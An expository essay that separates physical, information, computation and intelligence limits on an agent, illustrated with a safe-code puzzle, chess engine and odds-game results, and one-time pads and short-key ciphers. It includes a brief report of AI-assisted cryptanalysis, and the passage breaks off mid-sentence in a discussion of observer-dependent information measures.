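# Physics, knowledge, computation and intelligence as limits on what an agent can achieve

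## Four limits on an agent, and what it would mean to separate them

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on the world in pursuit of a goal. People, companies, chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners are all agents. Four kinds of limit can keep an agent from reaching its goal. The limit is physical if nothing with the agent's body and tools could reach the goal. It is an information limit if the agent lacks a fact on which the right action depends, such as the combination of a lock. It is a computation limit if the agent has every fact it needs but no time to finish the calculation, and an intelligence limit if it has both the facts and the time but still reasons badly.

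This difference matters a lot in arguments about superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance across nearly all domains. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe a common assumption that such a system would have ample headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. They point out that headroom can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it poorly. Their superintelligence has unlimited cognitive ability, computing power and memory. That is sensible for proving that a ceiling exists, but working out which of these assets would bring an ordinary agent closer to the ceiling requires a finer scale.

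### Four values on one scale

Suppose that every outcome has a score, and that the agent could find itself in any one of a set of possible worlds, each with its own probability. In one world the combination of the lock is 4821, in another it is 0375. Four averages over these worlds describe how the agent stands:

- V1, the omniscient benchmark, is the average score of an agent with the same body and tools that knows, in each world, every relevant fact and the consequences of every action.
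- V2 is the average score of the best policy for an agent that has only its own observations but can compute without limit. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do after any history of observations.
- V3 is the average score of the best program that the agent's machine can run.
- V4 is the average score of the program that the agent does run.

V1 marks the physical limit. The information limit is the gap between V1 and V2, the computation limit is the gap between V2 and V3, and the intelligence limit is the gap between V3 and V4.

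The top of the scale comes from a thought experiment of 1814. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every item in it, and was vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain". *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) divides the demon's powers into laws, data and computation. It also points out that Laplace introduced the demon as a contrast to human ignorance. Within two pages he explained that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the only difference between them is our ignorance. He was interested in probability as the tool for dealing with that ignorance.

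Laplace's demon only predicts, so V1 is how well an agent with ordinary physical abilities could do with the demon's knowledge. If no sequence of key presses opens the lock, V1 is low and more knowledge won't raise it. An agent that knows the consequences of every action also knows how a coin will land. Using V1 therefore means treating all bad luck as missing information, even when no observation could have supplied it, so the information gap can't always be closed.

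V2 is perfect rationality, the ideal of decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected value given the available information. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, stress that the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs, so perfect rationality "does not require omniscience". Economists have not always kept perfect rationality separate from omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the "economic man" of classical theory as an agent with complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", objected to all of these assumptions in 1955. He wanted a theory of choice that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that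 organisms actually have, a phrase that names two of the limits separately. Simon's own work centred on satisficing, in which an agent searches until it finds an option that meets a preset level of aspiration. Russell and Subramanian accept that this describes many real decision makers, but they do not think it provides a general method for designing a limited agent.

### What perfect information is worth

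Decision analysts call the gain from V2 to V1 the expected value of perfect information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* defines it as the extra profit a planner could expect from knowing, at planning time, how the uncertain events will turn out. It is also the most that any survey or investigation could be worth.

In a 1967 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard gives a small example that shows the calculation. A company is bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the company knows neither, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96. If a clairvoyant told the company its own cost, its expected profit would rise to 28/96. Learning the lowest rival bid instead would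 raise it to 54/96, and learning both would raise it to 56/96. So V2 is 27/96, V1 is 56/96, and the information gap is 29/96.

All of these are averages, and information can do harm in a single case. With probability 7/32, Howard's company ends up worse off for having learned its cost. For instance, it may learn that the cost is low, lower its bid, and win a contract it would have won at the higher price anyway. The four values are likewise averages, so V4 does not exceed V2 just because a fool may guess the combination at the first attempt.

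Computation can have a price too. In a 1968 paper in the same collection, Matheson used decision analysis to find the most economical way to carry out a computation, on the principle that an analysis is worth what it contributes to the decision.

### The best program for a machine

No real machine reaches V2 in an interesting environment, because working out expected values takes time. Russell and Subramanian compare four notions of rationality by how they deal with this. Perfect rationality ignores the time needed. Calculative rationality, which they say AI research had studied, requires only that the agent eventually return the answer that was right when it began to deliberate. A chess program with this property finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Metalevel rationality requires the best sequence of computations for each decision, taking into account the time spent computing.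 But choosing among computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. Bounded optimality, the notion they favour, applies to programs rather than to actions or computations. A bounded-optimal agent runs whichever program, of all those its machine can run, has the highest average score in a given class of environments, and V3 is that score.

Their running example is a machine that sorts letters and must choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three recognition rules, which in Russell and Subramanian's figures take two, five and seven seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the deadline falls after six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second rule and scores 0.5. A slightly faster computer could finish the seven-second rule in time, which would add 0.2. A program that runs the two-second rule first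 as a precaution is still running the five-second rule at the deadline, so it scores only 0.2. This loss of 0.3 comes from the program alone, since the computer, the letters and the rules are the same.

V3 is partly discovered and partly set by convention. Doyle (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, sees poor prospects for a single right theory of limited decision makers, partly because there are so many ways to weaken the ideal of rationality. Bounded optimality is especially useful here because it is measured on the same scale as the other values.

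### Why the values come in this order

Write V(f, E) for the score of policy f in world E, and p(E) for the probability of that world. Then:

V1 = Σ p(E) × [the highest V(f, E) that any policy reaches in E]

V2 = the highest value, over all policies f, of Σ p(E) × V(f, E)

The two lines differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. To get V1, we pick the best policy for each world and then average the scores, whereas to get V2, we average each policy's score over all the worlds and then pick the policy with the highest average. In any given world, the single policy chosen for V2 scores no higher than the best policy for that world, so V1 is at least as large as V2. They are equal if the agent's observations reveal everything that matters, or if the same behaviour is best in every world.

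Russell and Subramanian write Feasible(M) for the set of policies that some program on machine M can carry out in time. It is a subset of all policies, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole, so V2 is at least V3. The agent's actual program is one of those that the machine can run, so V3 is at least V4. When one adds the three gaps, the middle terms cancel:

(V1 − V2) + (V2 − V3) + (V3 − V4) = V1 − V4

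The shortfall therefore always equals the sum of the three gaps. This follows from how the gaps are defined, so it holds however the causes of the failure interact.

An agent does not need to observe a fact that holds in every possible world of the class, because the best policy can presuppose it. It needs observation only to learn what differs between worlds. An agent that does not know the laws of physics therefore has a poor program, and so lacks intelligence, if the laws are the same in all the worlds, but it lacks information if they vary. Either choice of worlds is acceptable, but we have to make it before we can say whether an agent is short of information or of intelligence.

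### A safe with a four-digit code

A safe opens to a four-digit code and allows 100 tries. An open safe scores 1 and a closed one 0. An omniscient agent would enter the right code, so V1 is 1. To an agent that knows nothing about the owner, all 10,000 codes are equally likely, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time and V2 is 0.01. V3 and V4 are also 0.01, since any machine can try 100 different codes. The whole shortfall of 0.99 comes from missing information, so a faster computer or a better program would not reduce it.

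Then the agent finds a note in the owner's handwriting saying that the code is the last four digits of 7 to the power 1,000,000. The note determines the code, but an agent that cannot calculate it is still guessing. A simple method is to start from 7 and multiply by 7 about a million times, keeping only the last four digits each time, because the digits further left never affect them. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, but a person with a pencil, at ten seconds per multiplication, would need almost four months without sleep.

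There is a much shorter way to find the code. Since 7 to the power 4 is 2401, 7 to the power 100 is 2401 to the power 25, or (1 + 2400) to the power 25. In the expansion, the first term is 1, the second is 25 × 2400 = 60,000, and every later term is a multiple of 2400 × 2400 = 5,760,000. All terms after the first therefore end in four zeros, so 7 to the power 100 ends in 0001. Multiplying numbers that end in 0001 gives another number that ends in 0001. Since 7 to the power 1,000,000 is 7 to the power 100 raised to the power 10,000, it also ends in 0001, which is the code.

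The chances of opening the safe are then as follows, for an agent that guesses whenever its method does not finish:

| What the agent has | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 1,000 multiplications, no shortcut | 1% | 1% |
| Time for 1,000,000 multiplications, no shortcut | 1% | 100% |
| Time for 1,000 multiplications and the shortcut | 1% | 100% |
| A drill | 100% | 100% |

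An agent in the top left corner gains nothing from the note alone. It also gains nothing from the extra computation alone, because without the note it has nothing to compute. Having both raises its chance of success from 1% to 100%. Inputs that raise each other's value in this way are complements. The long multiplication and the shortcut are substitutes, because an agent that has one has no use for the other.

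The drill leaves V1 at 1, because the omniscient agent could already open the safe from the keypad, but it raises the other three values to 1. Better tools can therefore make up for missing knowledge, computation or intelligence even when the physical limit was not the obstacle.

The shortcut also comes in degrees, which the table doesn't show. Someone who notices that powers of 7 are odd can rule out half the codes, which doubles the chance of success to 2%. Someone who sees that the last digits repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1 knows that the code ends in 1, which leaves 1,000 candidates and a 10% chance. Someone who works out that 7 to the power 4 ends in 01 knows that the code also ends in 01. That leaves 100 candidates for the 100 tries, so this agent is certain to open the safe without working out the whole code. The note alone is useless only to an agent that draws no conclusions from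 it.

In standard decision theory, an agent that holds the note but cannot use it does not lack information. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The statistician L. J. Savage worried about this assumption in 1967, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In his example, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. V2 rests on the same assumption, so the note alone raises V2 from 0.01 to 1, whether or not anyone can do the calculation.

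Computation can be a binding limit on an agent, meaning that relaxing it with the others held fixed would improve the outcome, even when the computation gap is zero. Suppose the agent has the note, time for 1,000 multiplications and no method except multiplying by 7. V1 and V2 are 1. V3 is also 1, because some program can find the answer in the time available. Even without the shortcut above, a program can reach the millionth power in 25 multiplications by squaring repeatedly. V4 is 0.01, so the whole shortfall counts toward the intelligence limit and none toward the computation limit. Yet the agent could open the safe with the same crude method on a faster machine, so computation is binding. The computation gap is still zero because it depends on what the best program could do with the machine, rather than on the program the agent has.

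V3 also depends on the choice of which notes could turn up. If the note about 7 were the only possible one, the best program would store the answer 0001 and do no arithmetic. V3 is informative only if we average over many notes, with different numbers and different powers, so that a program needs a general method to score well.

### Four senses of "separable"

People who ask whether information, computation and intelligence are separable may mean any of four questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

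They may be asking whether the limits are distinct in meaning, so that one can describe an agent that faces one limit and not the others. The safe without the note is an example in which only information is lacking. But the distinction is sharp only once it is clear what belongs to the agent. Suppose a friend does the million multiplications and hands over a slip of paper with 0001 on it. The slip is information if the friend is an outsider, but it is the result of the team's own computation if the friend and the agent form a team. Sunehag (2026) describes the same difficulty with language models in *From Grind to Grasp*. A controlling program often writes a model's prompts and checks its answers. The prompt is an input if the system is the model alone, but the system worked it out for itself if the program is included. Sunehag therefore fixes the boundary first, and then the amount of outside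 information, since a hint can reduce the work left to do. He defines a system's "grasp" as its performance across different budgets of work with that information held constant. Success that takes a lot of work, such as doing the million multiplications, is "grind".

Limits that differ in meaning can still be impossible to vary separately, just as nobody can change a sphere's surface area without changing its volume. Two limits on an agent are separable if one can be relaxed while the other stays fixed. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) run a test of this kind on paper in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. Their demon has unlimited computation and knows both the true law of change and the exact starting state. Its two apprentices can also compute without limit. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law but measures the starting state with a small error. The Freshman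 has the same error and a slightly wrong law. They forecast the density of fish in a pond, a chaotic system in which tiny differences grow quickly. With density on a scale from 0 to 1, the Freshman's law is never off by more than 0.005 in a single week. Frigg and colleagues followed 1,024 possible starting points under each law. After two and four weeks, the two forecasts overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they had almost nothing in common, and the Freshman gave high probability to outcomes that did not happen. The Senior Apprentice could not name the exact density either, but her probabilities stayed as good as her measurements allowed.

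Both apprentices have unlimited computation, so it cannot explain the difference between them. It is less clear whether information explains all of it. The Freshman lacks information because he does not know the true law, but he also trusts a nearly right law as if it were right. A perfectly rational agent would have divided its confidence among several laws. The thought experiment therefore changes one thing about the apprentices but may affect two limits, information and intelligence.

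Outside thought experiments, easing one limit often uses resources that could have eased another. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent as continually deciding how much computation, information, money, risk and human attention to spend on a decision. For example, an agent that spends an hour gathering facts has one less hour to think about them.

Even if the limits vary one at a time, their effects may not be additive. Relaxing two limits together may bring more or less than the sum of what relaxing each brings alone. In the safe example, the note alone adds 0 percentage points, the computation alone adds 0, and the two together add 99, so dividing the 99 points between them requires choosing a rule. Howard's bidding problem shows a milder version within the information limit. Knowing the cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid is worth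 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, which is 1/96 more than the sum. The three gaps can still be summed because they divide a single shortfall along a fixed series of benchmarks, whereas additivity of effects concerns what happens when someone changes the agent's situation.

Finally, even when effects add up, it may not be possible to work out each one from the evidence. A joint bank balance is the sum of what two people paid in, but you cannot tell from the balance how much each person paid. With agents, V4 is usually the only one of the four values that can be observed directly. V3 is particularly hard to determine. Russell and Subramanian note that a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with some twenty million digits, and that they have not identified which of them plays the best chess.

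An onlooker who knew no number theory and watched the agent multiply by 7 until time ran out would say that it needed a faster machine. Someone who had noticed how 7 to the power 100 ends would say that it needed a better idea. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on questions that even a superintelligence could not answer, contends that such uncertainty about what is missing is normal. It distinguishes barriers that the right idea would overcome from those that require more resources or more data, but it concedes that people often find out whether a shortcut exists only by searching for it, and that a failed search may be their only evidence. A failed search doesn't prove that there is no shortcut, since the next person to look may find one.

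## Chess: known rules, limited calculation

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan points out in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that chess has no hidden cards, unlike poker, and no element of chance, unlike backgammon. Its rules are short, and they determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost for the player to move. A player with unlimited computation could therefore find perfect moves from the rules and the position alone. Against a perfect opponent the information gap is zero, so any shortfall comes from computation or intelligence.

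Minimax, the method for finding perfect moves, works backwards from the end of the game. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has two replies to each, and the game then ends. A win for White scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

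Black chooses the reply with the lower score, so each move is worth the lower of the two scores in its row. White chooses B, the move with the highest value, and the game is a draw. White can win with A or C only if Black makes a mistake. In a longer game, the same rule gives the value of every position one move from the end, then two moves from the end, and so on back to the start.

Once White knows that B is worth ½ and that Black's first reply to C wins for Black, White can ignore the second reply to C. Alpha-beta search skips such replies without ever changing the answer. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five by each side, means examining about 35^10 positions, or nearly 3 × 10^15. By Regan's figures, alpha-beta can reduce the 35 continuations per move to about six, which brings the total down to 60 million. Modern programs reduce the continuations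 to fewer than two per move, and the total to about a thousand positions, by searching less deeply after moves that looked poor in an earlier round. Unlike alpha-beta, this can miss a good move, but it usually helps.

### How much of chess is solved

Even these methods cannot search the whole game. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that about 10^120 games of chess are possible, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe (Báo Mới, *Google DeepMind và OpenAI đối mặt thách thức giải mã cờ vua*). As of December 2026, nobody had proved whether perfect play leads to a draw, though nearly everyone believes it does.

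Researchers have solved some smaller games. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work on checkers in 1989 and proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. According to My Modern Met's *Here's What a Perfect Game of Checkers Looks Like, According to Researchers*, the team built a database of about 39 trillion endgame positions and searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in the database. Hiroki Takizawa announced the same result for Othello in 2023. Boing Boing's *Othello solved* (2023) quotes his estimate that the game has about 10^28 possible positions, of which he had to explore far fewer than earlier research had predicted. Both solutions are "weak", meaning they settle the game from its normal starting position but not from every position that could arise.

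In chess, exact answers exist only for endgames. Programmers work backwards from checkmate and store the results in tablebases. A game starts with 32 pieces, and tablebases now cover every position with up to seven, including the kings. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 distinct positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, so the eighth piece multiplies the work by about 90.

A partial eight-piece tablebase shows how much calculation a good idea can save. Evaluating an ending requires knowing the value of every ending that pawn promotion could lead to, and for a single type of eight-piece ending that can mean generating 175 others. Lichess' *Op1* describes how Marc Bourzutschky avoided most of this work by keeping to positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position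 whose value is already known. The resulting tables fill 63 tebibytes. They cover only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

Every entry in a chess tablebase follows from the rules, so a player with unlimited computation would gain nothing by downloading one, though human players can gain a lot. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who built the chess computer Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with king and queen against king and rook while Belle defended using a perfect tablebase. Browne knew the rules, could see all four pieces and had a won position, but he failed. After extensive study he tried again and captured the rook on move 50, the last move the rules allowed.

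### New programs on old computers, and the reverse

Chess programs have become much stronger, partly because computers got faster and partly because programmers found better methods. Researchers can separate these causes by running a new program on an old computer or an old program on a new one. They compare programs using Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points higher should score 64% of the available game points, and one rated 200 points higher should score about 76%.

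*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of its kind, played slowed versions of itself and older programs, with varying limits on how many positions it could examine. Slowed to the speed of a 1994 home computer, it played at an Elo rating of about 2850, the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997. A follow-up by the same experimenter, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, matched old processors to Stockfish's speed more directly and found that the program would have needed a home computer from 1997, not 1994, to reach that level. Home computers running the programs of their own day reached it only around 2006, so the newer program made up for roughly ten years of hardware progress.

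In the follow-up, Stockfish 8 passed Kasparov's level when searching somewhere between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, so it could examine that many in less than a millisecond. The comparison with Kasparov is loose, however, because games between computers do not count toward human ratings, as Regan notes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also asked for the opposite swap, an old engine on new hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Good home processors became about eight times faster between those years, and an eightfold increase in computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a public rating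 list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other. Hardware therefore explains 30–50% of the progress and better programs 50–70%, at least in the very fast games tested.

Over a longer period, programs matter more. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, had a rating of 2415 on a Pentium of its day. In a test on rented cloud computers, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on equal hardware, drew 18 and won none. That result puts Rebel at about 2689 on a modern machine. Faster hardware therefore accounts for 274 of the 1,215 points, or 23%, between Rebel on its original computer and Stockfish 13 on a new one.

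These percentages do not add up as neatly as they seem to. Combining the Rebel figures with the slowdown experiment for Stockfish 8 gives all four pairings:

| | Computer of the mid-1990s | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2870 | 3302 |

The entry of 2870 assumes that Stockfish examines 90,000 positions per move, as Rebel did on the Pentium. The new computer alone adds 274 points and the new program alone about 455, but together they add 887, nearly 160 more than the sum. These figures are rough because the ratings come from different lists. Still, the newer program gains more from a fast computer than the older one does, so the two inputs are complements here. Christiano anticipated this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which distinguished improvements that would help on any computer from those that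 adapt programs to bigger ones.

Historical records alone can give a very different answer from the swaps. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. But programmers were also improving their methods over those decades, and a regression can attribute the resulting gains to computing power. The 88% is therefore weak evidence that faster computers alone would have produced most of the improvement. The swaps avoid this problem because they change one factor and hold the other fixed.

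### Diminishing returns

In a January 2018 post for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that the best chess programs' ratings had risen in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially. He used this to argue against I. J. Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. If designing machines is like chess, and a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T would grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this plausible but did not claim to know it.

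In the Stockfish 8 experiment, returns diminished faster than they would have if each doubling of computation had added the same number of points. Halving the computation from 17.5 million positions per move reduced playing strength by 14 points, while halving it from 8,500 reduced it by 335. The exact curve depends on the program. Houdini 3 gained at least 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 points at around one million.

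Some readers objected that Felten's straight line depended on his choice of scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that exponentiating every Elo rating would give a scale that makes the same predictions but shows exponential progress. He preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI. That is a reason to use Elo for ranking players, but it does not show that 100 points represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

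Tasks with more familiar units are a better test, and several show the same pattern. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree and protein structure predictions by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. These estimates also come from regressions, so they may overstate the effect of computing power. If they do, Felten's argument would be stronger.

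Felten's pattern suits tasks in which an unfinished calculation already gives a fairly good answer. It does not fit tasks like the long multiplication in the safe example, which was worth almost nothing until its last step. Small gains in skill can also have large consequences. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives this as one of its replies to arguments from diminishing returns, and chess ratings illustrate it. A player with a 64% chance of winning each game, with no draws, has a better than 99% chance of winning a 101-game match.

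Chess ratings have a ceiling on any scale, because no one can play better than perfectly. Felten imagines a player who errs once every two games. Against a perfect opponent, this player would draw the half of the games played without error and so score at least 25%, which means that perfect play is at most about 200 points better. Regan generalises the argument: if a program can draw 90% of its games against any opponent, it scores at least 45%, and no opponent can be rated more than about 35 points above it. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) reports that the vast majority of games between programs already end in draws.

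The highest possible chess rating is harder to determine. Felten cites Regan's estimate of around 3600, but Stockfish 14 was later rated 3745 on one list of programs. Lists set their ratings differently, so this does not refute the estimate. In any case, play much stronger than any human's was possible. By 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had ever reached.

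### Playing without a queen

Pieces are chess's closest equivalent to physical resources, and a player can give some up before the game starts. Games played this way are called odds games. Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays them against people online. In the table, "3+2" means each player has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move. The results come from VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

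| Leela gives up | Human's time | Human side | Score (human–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin, former US champion | 4.5–3.5 |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, elite grandmaster | 2–14 |
| Rook | 90+30 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 9–22 |
| Rook | Mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 14.5–44.5 |
| Rook | 3+2 | Nakamura | 4.5–9.5 |
| Queen, for a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong, elite grandmaster | 20–14 |
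| Queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Nakamura | Drawn match |

A rook is a huge advantage between equal players, yet some of the best players in the world lose to the chess engine Leela at blitz even when they start a rook ahead. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games in the queen-for-knight challenge at 3+1 (three minutes plus one second per move), and only Xiong came out ahead. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped the human a great deal.

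More time helps people because it gives them more computation. In the slow matches Leela still moved instantly or at blitz speed, so the extra time went almost entirely to its opponents. At rook odds, Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters but only 2321 in the slow tournament. The difference of about 600 points is only a rough measure of the effect of extra time, because the two groups of opponents were very different and many players in the slow tournament were young and probably underrated. Leela Chess Zero estimates that, at slow time controls, an evenly matched opponent would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

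In these games, skill made up for missing material only because the opponents made mistakes. With perfect play on both sides, a player who starts without a queen would almost certainly lose to an opponent who starts without a knight, however intelligent that player was. Even in the slow tournament, no human who played with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela at rook odds. An opponent who overlooked nothing would have kept the extra rook and won, but Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage in complicated positions where its opponents overlooked something.

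Minimax is also of little use to the weaker side. If every move loses against perfect play, minimax gives them all the same value, so it can't help the player choose. The player needs to know which moves this particular opponent will find difficult. Missing information is therefore a limit even in chess, where both players see the whole board, because neither knows what the other will overlook.

Leela's odds programs assume an opponent of a fixed level that depends on the odds, rather than adapting to the person at the board, according to a comment attributed to Kaufman in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way* (2025). They also avoid exchanging pieces, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. Special training helped too. In 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat ordinary Leela 7–3 at knight odds in fast games. The project then switched to a version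 for odds play that was better at inducing human mistakes, and it beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5, also at knight odds. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes networks trained for particular odds as much stronger than the ordinary network with adjusted settings.

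## Codes and open problems: missing keys, long searches and undiscovered methods

Unlike a chess player, a codebreaker starts without a crucial fact, the key. Whether computation or intelligence can make up for the missing key depends on the code. Neither can break a correctly used one-time pad. Unlimited computation would break most codes in use, but nobody knows how much computation a better method could save.

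### The one-time pad

The unbreakable code is the one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a secret pad of random letters, as long as the message, and use it only once. Each letter stands for a number, from A = 0 to Z = 25. To encrypt the message, the sender adds each letter of the pad to the letter in the same position in the message, going back to A after Z. The receiver subtracts the pad to recover the message.

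Suppose that an army will attack from one of two sides, and its commander sends either NORTH or SOUTH. With the pad QXBFM, NORTH becomes DLSYT. A defender who intercepts DLSYT can try every possible pad. QXBFM turns it back into NORTH, but LXYFM turns it into SOUTH, and for any other five letters there is a pad that produces them too. There are 26^5, or 11,881,376, equally likely pads. Exactly one of them turns NORTH into DLSYT, and exactly one turns SOUTH into DLSYT, so the defender was equally likely to see DLSYT in either case. If the defender began with a 70% probability that the attack would come from the north, the probability after the interception is:

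0.7 × (1/11,881,376) ÷ [0.7 × (1/11,881,376) + 0.3 × (1/11,881,376)] = 0.7

Claude Shannon made this property the definition of perfect secrecy in 1949. For every message M and every ciphertext C, P(M | C) = P(M), so seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message. If guarding the right side scores 1 and guarding the wrong side scores 0, then V1 is 1 and V2 is 0.7, however fast the defender's computer is. A scout on the northern road could raise the score by bringing new information.

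Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. With fewer keys, an eavesdropper could try them all and rule out every message that none of them produces. The sender must also never reuse a pad. No amount of skill can break a message whose pad is used only once, but if two messages share a pad, anyone can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the messages. Few pairs of sensible messages have any given difference, so knowing it narrows down what the two messages could be. In 1942 Soviet printers duplicated some pads, and American codebreakers in the Venona project eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

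### Short keys

Most modern codes use one short key for messages of any length. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for example, accepts keys of 128 bits. That allows 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, different keys. An eavesdropper who tested 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to test them all, which is several hundred times the age of the universe.

Yet the ciphertext is usually enough to determine the message. A 100-character English message might be stored in 800 bits. If English carries about two bits of information per character, a generous estimate, then roughly 2^200 of the 2^800 possible strings are sensible English. Decrypting with a wrong key gives an effectively random string, which has about a 2^-600 chance of being sensible English. With 2^128 wrong keys, the chance that any of them gives a sensible message is about 2^-472. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation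 could therefore recognise the right key and read the message. V2 is 1 and the information gap is zero, although the eavesdropper has never seen the key.

Learning the key would still help, just as a tablebase helps a grandmaster who already knows the rules. An agent that steals the 16-byte key can avoid 10^13 years of computation and the energy the search would consume.

The figure of 10^13 years holds only if the eavesdropper has no better method than trying keys one by one, which nobody has proved for AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for better methods. They improved an existing attack on AES by removing a step that required 256 guesses (The Hacker News, 2026). But the attack works only against a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual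 ten, and it still needs an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker.

The researchers had more success with HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. They exploited a symmetry in its mathematical structure that earlier attacks had not used. According to CyberScoop, this halves HAWK's effective key strength. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key would reduce the search from 2^128 steps to 2^64. At the same speed, the search time would fall from 10^13 years to 18 seconds. Anthropic's published program recovers keys only for a small version of HAWK, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Earlier attackers had access to HAWK's published design but lacked the idea for this attack.

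### Randomness that depends on the observer

A short key can also imitate a one-time pad. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no fast program can reliably tell from truly random bits. Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. If the sender and receiver share a 128-bit seed, each can stretch it into a million bits and use those as the pad. An eavesdropper with unlimited computation could try every seed until one fitted, but one with an ordinary computer could not reliably tell the million bits from random ones. Replacing a true pad with a pseudorandom one therefore turns an information limit into a computation limit.

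Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They could not exist if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and much of cryptography depends on that being true.

Shannon's theory gives the million pseudorandom bits an information content of only 128 bits, because the seed determines the rest. That is right for an unlimited observer but of little use to a limited one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measures that take the observer's computation into account. They consider descriptions of data that have two parts. The first is a program that gives a probability to everything the data might have been. The second is a code that picks out the actual data, which takes more bits the less probable the program made them. Data with a probability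 of 1/8, for instance, take three bits. The program must finish within a time limit, and among all programs that do, the best one minimises this sum:

length of the program + average of log2(1/probability of the data)

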